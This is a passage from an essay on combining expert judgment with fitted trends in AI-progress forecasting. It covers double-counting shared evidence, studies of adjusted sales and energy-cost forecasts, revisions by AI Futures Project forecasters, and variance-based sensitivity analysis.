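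Forecasters also use one another's estimates. Kokotajlo partly deferred to his colleagues Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt on the doubling time of the coding speedup. With a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5, the simple speedup method would have given November 2027 instead of May 2028. The deference was probably sensible, but it makes Kokotajlo's forecast less useful as a check on Lifland's.

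Suppose, with invented weights, that Kokotajlo's estimate is half his own view, a quarter Lifland's and a quarter Greenblatt's. A reader who takes a simple average of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates then unintentionally gives Lifland's view 62.5% of the weight, Kokotajlo's 25% and Greenblatt's 12.5%.

One result can also enter a single forecast at two points. P-Zero Research's work on AI's research judgment influenced both Halstead's parameters for that skill and his later adjustment to the Automated Coder's date. This may be legitimate, because the parameters describe how research judgment improves and how much it is worth, while the adjustment is based on the idea that good research judgment is a sign that human-level coding is near. It would be double-counting only if the faster research in the model already brought the date forward for the same reason.

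By November the August agreement looked much less reassuring. After METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, earlier than even Kokotajlo had expected in August. They all moved in the same direction in response to one new estimate, as we would expect if their August forecasts shared a large error. The new consensus calls for the same caution, because forecasters who all moved to 2027 in response to the same METR estimate don't independently confirm it.

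### Remedies and what they cost

*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) argues for either producing experts with relatively independent opinions or using a method that allows for their dependence. Neither approach has become standard. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, still lists correlated experts as a major challenge.

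The cleanest remedy is to ask the expert for a prior before showing them the data. In the running example, the expert would then give the original 16 months, which the modeler can safely update. However, it is hard to find an expert on AI progress who has not seen the trend, and asking someone to imagine not having seen it is a poor substitute. Old written forecasts can help, since a forecast from 2020 cannot reflect data from 2023, though it may reflect earlier data from the same series.

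The same principle applies within a group. Zeckhauser cites experiments in which face-to-face discussion often made a group's opinion less accurate than a simple average of its members' opinions. Discussion is still the best way to find out which evidence the experts share, so the modeler should record everyone's estimate beforehand.

A modeler can instead accept that the expert knows the trend and ask only about what the trend leaves out. Suppose the expert thinks progress will be slower than the fit by a factor of 1.25, with a log standard deviation of 0.2, because of hardware problems that the data do not yet reflect. The median becomes 10.5 months and the interval 5.2 to 21. The interval is wider than the fit's because the adjustment is uncertain. This approach suits AI forecasting well, but the expert may list reasons, such as ideas getting harder to find, that have been slowing progress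 all along, so the fit already includes their effect.

Another option is to split the data, so that the expert sees one half and the modeler updates on the other. If the split is by date, each half covers half the years and gives the slope with only an eighth of the full data's precision. Together the halves keep a quarter of the precision, and the other three quarters, which came from comparing early levels with late ones, is lost. Giving the expert every second model instead preserves the full span of years, but neighboring models share innovations, so the halves are not fully independent.

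If the expert has used part of the data, the modeler can discount the likelihood by raising it to a power *a* between zero and one. With normal distributions, this multiplies the fit's precision by *a*. For example, an expert who started at 16 months might say 11.7 months after taking half of the fit's evidence into account.

| Power a | Median | 95% interval, months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the fit) | 11.7 months | 6.7 to 20.7 |
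| 0.5 (correct) | 10.5 months | 6.6 to 16.8 |
| 1 (use it in full) | 10.0 months | 6.7 to 14.9 |

Nobody can observe *a*, but a rough guess is much better than setting it to 1 by default. Reporting the forecast at several values of *a* would show how much the guess matters.

Dividing out the shared information is more exact when the modeler knows what it was. The combined density is the expert's density times the model's, divided by the density they share. With normal distributions, this means subtracting precisions. Removing the fit from an expert's estimate of 10.5 months leaves a precision of 17.7 − 11.5, or 6.2, and recovers the original estimate of 16 months. Multiplying by the same fit would lead back to 10.5, so the division is useful when the modeler wants to replace the fit, for instance with a version with 1.5 times the spread. The result is 12.0 months, with an interval of 6.7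 to 21.

However, subtraction magnifies small errors. If the expert gives a log standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.237, the recovered prior moves from 16 months to about 19. If the expert's spread is wider than the fit's, the remaining precision is negative, which no distribution can have. That usually means the expert did not accept the fit as stated.

Pooling with weights that add up to one avoids these questions about history. A logarithmic pool with half the weight on the informed expert and half on the fit has an interval of 5.8 to 16.1 months, which is not too narrow. But its median is 9.6 months, the same as after counting the fit twice, because the fit still has extra influence on the center. The pool's interval also doesn't narrow to reflect evidence that is separate.

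### Discarding what is new

A modeler who worries too much about overlap can make the opposite mistake and ignore the expert. If the expert's 16-month estimate came from knowledge outside the data, dropping it leaves only the fit's estimate of 8.4 months. The chance of a halving time above one year is then 11%, compared with 29% when both estimates are used.

The value of an expert's judgment depends on how much it adds to the fit, which may have little to do with how accurate it is alone. Suppose the fit has a log standard deviation of 0.3. Adding an equally accurate source whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the fit's reduces the spread only to 0.285. Adding a much less accurate expert, with a log standard deviation of 0.5 but independent errors, reduces it to 0.257. Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work by Robin Hogarth, which similarly concluded that adding people who lower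 a group's average correlation can be worth more than adding the most accurate individuals.

AI forecasters do have evidence that fitted trends don't include. METR's staff saw internal data at Anthropic that isn't in any regression on public benchmarks. Lifland slightly raised his estimates of AI's progress in research judgment because of P-Zero's evaluation, which had not yet been published. In both cases the expert could say which evidence was new, and modelers can reasonably ask this of anyone whose forecast they plan to combine with a fitted trend. An expert whose only evidence is the trend adds nothing to it, but one who knows about a failed training run or an unpublished test should change the forecast, even after the modeler removes the evidence that the expert and the trend share.

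## Whether the added judgment improves forecasts

To find out whether adding judgment improves forecasts, a researcher needs many forecasts recorded before and after someone adjusted them, along with the outcomes. AI forecasting has only a handful of such records, but companies that forecast their own sales have thousands.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. At each company, software produced a statistical forecast, which planners could adjust if they expected something unusual, such as a promotion. The adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and they more often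 went in the wrong direction.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper from the same project, gives the errors in detail. Three of the companies were manufacturers forecasting a month ahead, and the fourth was a retailer forecasting a week ahead. The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Median error before | Median error after | Mean error before | Mean error after |
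|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20% | 18% | 29% | 40% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 21% | 16% | 47% | 27% |
| Retailer, upward | 21% | 43% | 32% | 65% |
| Retailer, downward | 25% | 21% | 41% | 29% |

When the manufacturers' planners adjusted forecasts upward, the typical error fell but the average error rose, because a few of the adjustments were far too large. The retailer's planners did worst, probably because they confused forecasting demand with deciding how much stock to hold. Repeating the latest sales figure would have been more accurate than using the retailer's software, so some of the benefit of the retailer's downward adjustments came from correcting poor software forecasts.

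Large adjustments probably did better because planners made them when they had good information. The manufacturers' planners chose the right direction for 74% of their larger upward adjustments and 55% of their smaller ones. Forbidding small adjustments didn't help when Fildes and colleagues tried it on later data. For the manufacturers, the mean error rose from 43% to 45% on upward adjustments and from 30% to 36% on downward ones, since many small downward changes had been useful. Halving every adjustment reduced the mean error for upward changes and increased it for downward ones. The best correction used each company's past record to estimate how much weight its planners' adjustments deserved. It cut the retailer's mean error on upward adjustments from 48% to 27%.

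These results support adjusting an AI trend for a specific event that the data don't reflect. They give much weaker support for adjusting it because of general unease, such as Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes. In laboratory experiments that Fildes and colleagues review, people often changed statistical forecasts without any extra information because they saw patterns in random noise. They kept doing so even when a display showed that it was costing them money.

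The finding about direction probably doesn't carry over to AI forecasting, because planners have reason to hope for high sales, while AI forecasters disagree about whether fast progress would be good news. AI forecasters also get feedback much more slowly. The planners learned the outcome within weeks, yet about a third of their adjustments still went in the wrong direction.

### Expert and model forecasts of energy costs

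Energy technologies are a closer match for AI inputs, because the forecasts concern rates of technological progress over several years. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six of these technologies with forecasts from four statistical methods. The methods projected costs from either time or cumulative production, using only data from before each forecast date.

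The statistical methods did better than the experts, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research center. The statistical 5–95% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the statistical medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches were too pessimistic, predicting costs higher than the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies.

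The experts in these surveys gave their own cost forecasts instead of adjusting a fitted one. The study is evidence against replacing a fitted forecast with an expert's, but it doesn't test whether an expert could have improved the fitted one. The sample is also small, and the researchers warn against generalizing from a few technologies with correlated costs and from forecasts of at most ten years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, six technologies would provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones.

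Still, two of the findings matter for AI. An expert who had simply slowed the fitted trends, as Cotra did with algorithmic progress in 2020, would have made most of these forecasts worse. Experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the statistical methods did in forecasts for 2030, so a modeler should usually widen an expert's stated range.

Experts may do better when the question is about something they can observe. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customization they needed, then used data on other technologies to convert the answers into rates of cost reduction. In a test on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual ones by 83% to 100%. Overlap is a lenient test because a wide range passes easily, but it is sensible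 to ask experts about the technology and use data to estimate the rates. An AI engineer, for example, probably knows more about whether a new training method works on larger models than about what the halving time will be in the 2030s.

### Adjusted and unadjusted AI forecasts

In April 2025 the AI 2027 timelines model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved it to 2030. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement of its new model, he wrote that 2030 "looks more right". The main change since April was in the modeling, which now predicted later dates. Neither forecast could yet be checked against the outcome, because both dates were still in the future and no superhuman coder had arrived.

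Eleven months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, after a single METR report and a filtered version of their model pointed to much faster progress. Such a system could also do the coding, so if it arrives in 2027, both forecasts from April 2025 were too late, but December 2028 was closer. Lifland's next adjustment, from late 2030 to mid-2032, would also have been in the wrong direction.

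He adjusted a second output in December 2025, and that change looks better so far. With his inputs, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The group's November forecasts fit a fast takeoff better than a slow one. He made this change to account for a specific omission, whereas he based the delay largely on mistakes he couldn't name. The same pattern appears in the sales data, but two adjustments by one person are very weak evidence for it.

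Kokotajlo's intuition, by contrast, put the arrival of the Automated Coder earlier than the model did, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. The November evidence supports his intuition. He had some reason to trust it, since he wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, almost entirely from intuition and thinks it has held up well. However, the group's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

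Assessments of the *AI 2027* scenario have also varied with the date and the measure. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

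Cotra's January 2026 forecast is easier to check because it predicted a measured quantity for the end of the same year. The trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours. If we treat the 40-hour tasks that Faisal reported in November as the outcome, her adjustment removed about a quarter of the trend's error on a log scale.

Within weeks she considered 24 hours much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. She was right to revise upward. Her first adjustment, a formal Bayesian update to about 26 hours, helped a little but was still below the November figure by a factor of 1.5. Her second went too far, since 100 hours is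 above that figure by a factor of 2.5. These comparisons are provisional because the November figure is rough.

### Why these cases can't settle the question

Most of these comparisons judge a forecast by a later one, and forecasters can change their minds again, as Lifland's two opposite verdicts on December 2028 show. If METR's estimate of the acceleration turns out to be too high, a forecast of 2030 could look better again.

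Several of the verdicts also rest on the same METR report, so the cases are closely linked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many other people revising their timelines in response to that report.

It is also hard to compare a model with judgment when the model's inputs come from its authors' judgment, because the model then poorly represents a forecast made without judgment. Lifland told Filan in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the group produced its timelines forecast fairly late, when changing the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of work. The forecast mainly explained reasoning the group already had.

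Testing whether judgment helps would take many forecasts, even if they were all independent and resolved. Suppose judgment improves 60% of forecasts, which would be a useful skill. In a set of ten, it would still worsen more forecasts than it improved about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this skill from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need nearly 200 independent forecasts. Fildes and colleagues had over 12,000 adjusted forecasts.

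### Finding the judgments that matter

Without a long record, forecasters can at least find out which inputs are worth arguing about. Variance-based sensitivity analysis calculates how much of the uncertainty in a model's output would disappear if someone learned the true value of one input. For an output Y and an input x, the share is

S = 1 − (average variance of Y once x is known) ÷ (variance of Y).

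To estimate the average variance of Y when x is fixed, the analyst sets x to one value, lets the other inputs vary, and records the variance of Y. The analyst repeats this for many values of x drawn from its distribution, then averages the variances.

In Tadepalli's model, Y is one if AI progress can keep accelerating on its own and zero if it can't. Since 49% of the draws are ones, the variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.25. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would cut the variance to about 0.14 on average, a reduction of 45%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress are ones, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

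| Input | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research inputs | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths | 2% |
| Substitution between research tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | under 1% |
| All inputs except efficiency, together | 24% |

The shares of 45% and 24% leave 31%, which disappears only if we learn efficiency progress and the other inputs together. For example, knowing that efficiency grows by 0.9 log units a year doesn't help much until we also know whether research inputs grow by 0.8 or 1.0.

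A forecaster using this model should spend time on the four efficiency estimates and very little on time horizons, even though time horizons are the input that forecasters discuss most.

Each input's share of the forecast's variance depends on how widely the forecaster lets that input vary, which is itself a judgment. If the number of halvings needed to reach a milestone has a log standard deviation of 0.3 and the halving time has one of 0.295, the halving time accounts for 49% of the variance in the logarithm of the waiting time. Multiplying the halving time's log standard deviation by 1.5 raises that share to 69%, even with no new evidence about algorithms. An input can therefore look unimportant just because its interval is too narrow.

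Tadepalli's range for time-horizon growth, for instance, comes from METR's fit to data since 2023 and excludes the slower rate since 2019. The omission matters little because, at the baseline, the slower rate would reduce the return on capability progress from 3.45 to about 2.3, still above the model's threshold of 1. The choice of distribution for efficiency matters more. Replacing Tadepalli's averaged log-normal with a true mixture of the same four sources would raise efficiency's share from 45% to roughly 54%.

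The analysis also leaves out any choice that the simulation holds fixed, such as the rule for pooling the efficiency estimates. Forecasters can test these choices by rerunning the model with each alternative and comparing the results.

### Tests a forecaster can run

Publishing the fitted and adjusted distributions side by side lets readers score both later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) does this. It also separates the median of the simulations from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, because the two can differ significantly. Comparing an adjusted median with the wrong one would attribute to judgment a difference that came from the calculation.

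It helps to record the size of each adjustment and the reason for it. Three of the four sales-forecasting systems that Fildes and colleagues studied had a place for notes, but planners filled it in so erratically that they couldn't explain their past adjustments from the notes.

Forecasters can then score both distributions on quantities that resolve soon, such as next year's time horizon or training compute. A common measure is the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the outcome. A log-normal distribution with the spread of Cotra's January forecast gives a 40-hour outcome 1.4 times as much density with her median of 24 hours as with the trend's 20 hours. That is very weak evidence for her adjustment, since it would take nine or ten independent results this favorable to reach odds of 20 to 1.

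Averaging the scores is a better test than counting wins, particularly when the adjustment is a wider interval. If a normal distribution's standard deviation is multiplied by 1.5, the wider version scores better only when the outcome is more than 1.2 of the original standard deviations from the center. Even if the wider distribution is exactly right, the narrow one scores better 58% of the time. The wider one still has the better average score because its wins are, on average, much larger than its losses.

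Forecasts can be tested without waiting for new outcomes by refitting the trend on data up to an earlier date and comparing its predictions with the later data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used this method to rank six formulas for technology costs on data from 62 technologies. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, ranked first.

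A forecaster can test an adjustment on past data by turning it into a rule, such as "lengthen the fitted halving time by a quarter". This rule would have changed Cotra's 2020 fit for algorithms from 16 months to 20, further from the later estimate of 7.6 months. The test is fair only if the forecaster writes the rule before seeing how it performs, which is hard for anyone who already knows the history. The test should also use the figures available at the time, since METR has revised some of its early time horizons.

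The last test is to calculate what the chosen inputs imply about things people can observe. A halving time of 16 months means that in two years a developer will need 2.8 times less compute to match today's performance, whereas 8.4 months means 7.2 times less. The same test applies to scenarios. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that *AI 2027* had AI speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, a speedup that METR or a company could try to measure long before a superhuman coder arrives.

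Inputs that look reasonable separately can together imply a growth rate that conflicts with estimates of past growth. Genewein and colleagues' yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware and 2.5 for spending imply that computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute has been growing fivefold. Over five years, the gap compounds to a factor of about four. Longer training runs might explain some of it. If so, the forecaster should add run length as an input and decide how much longer runs can get.
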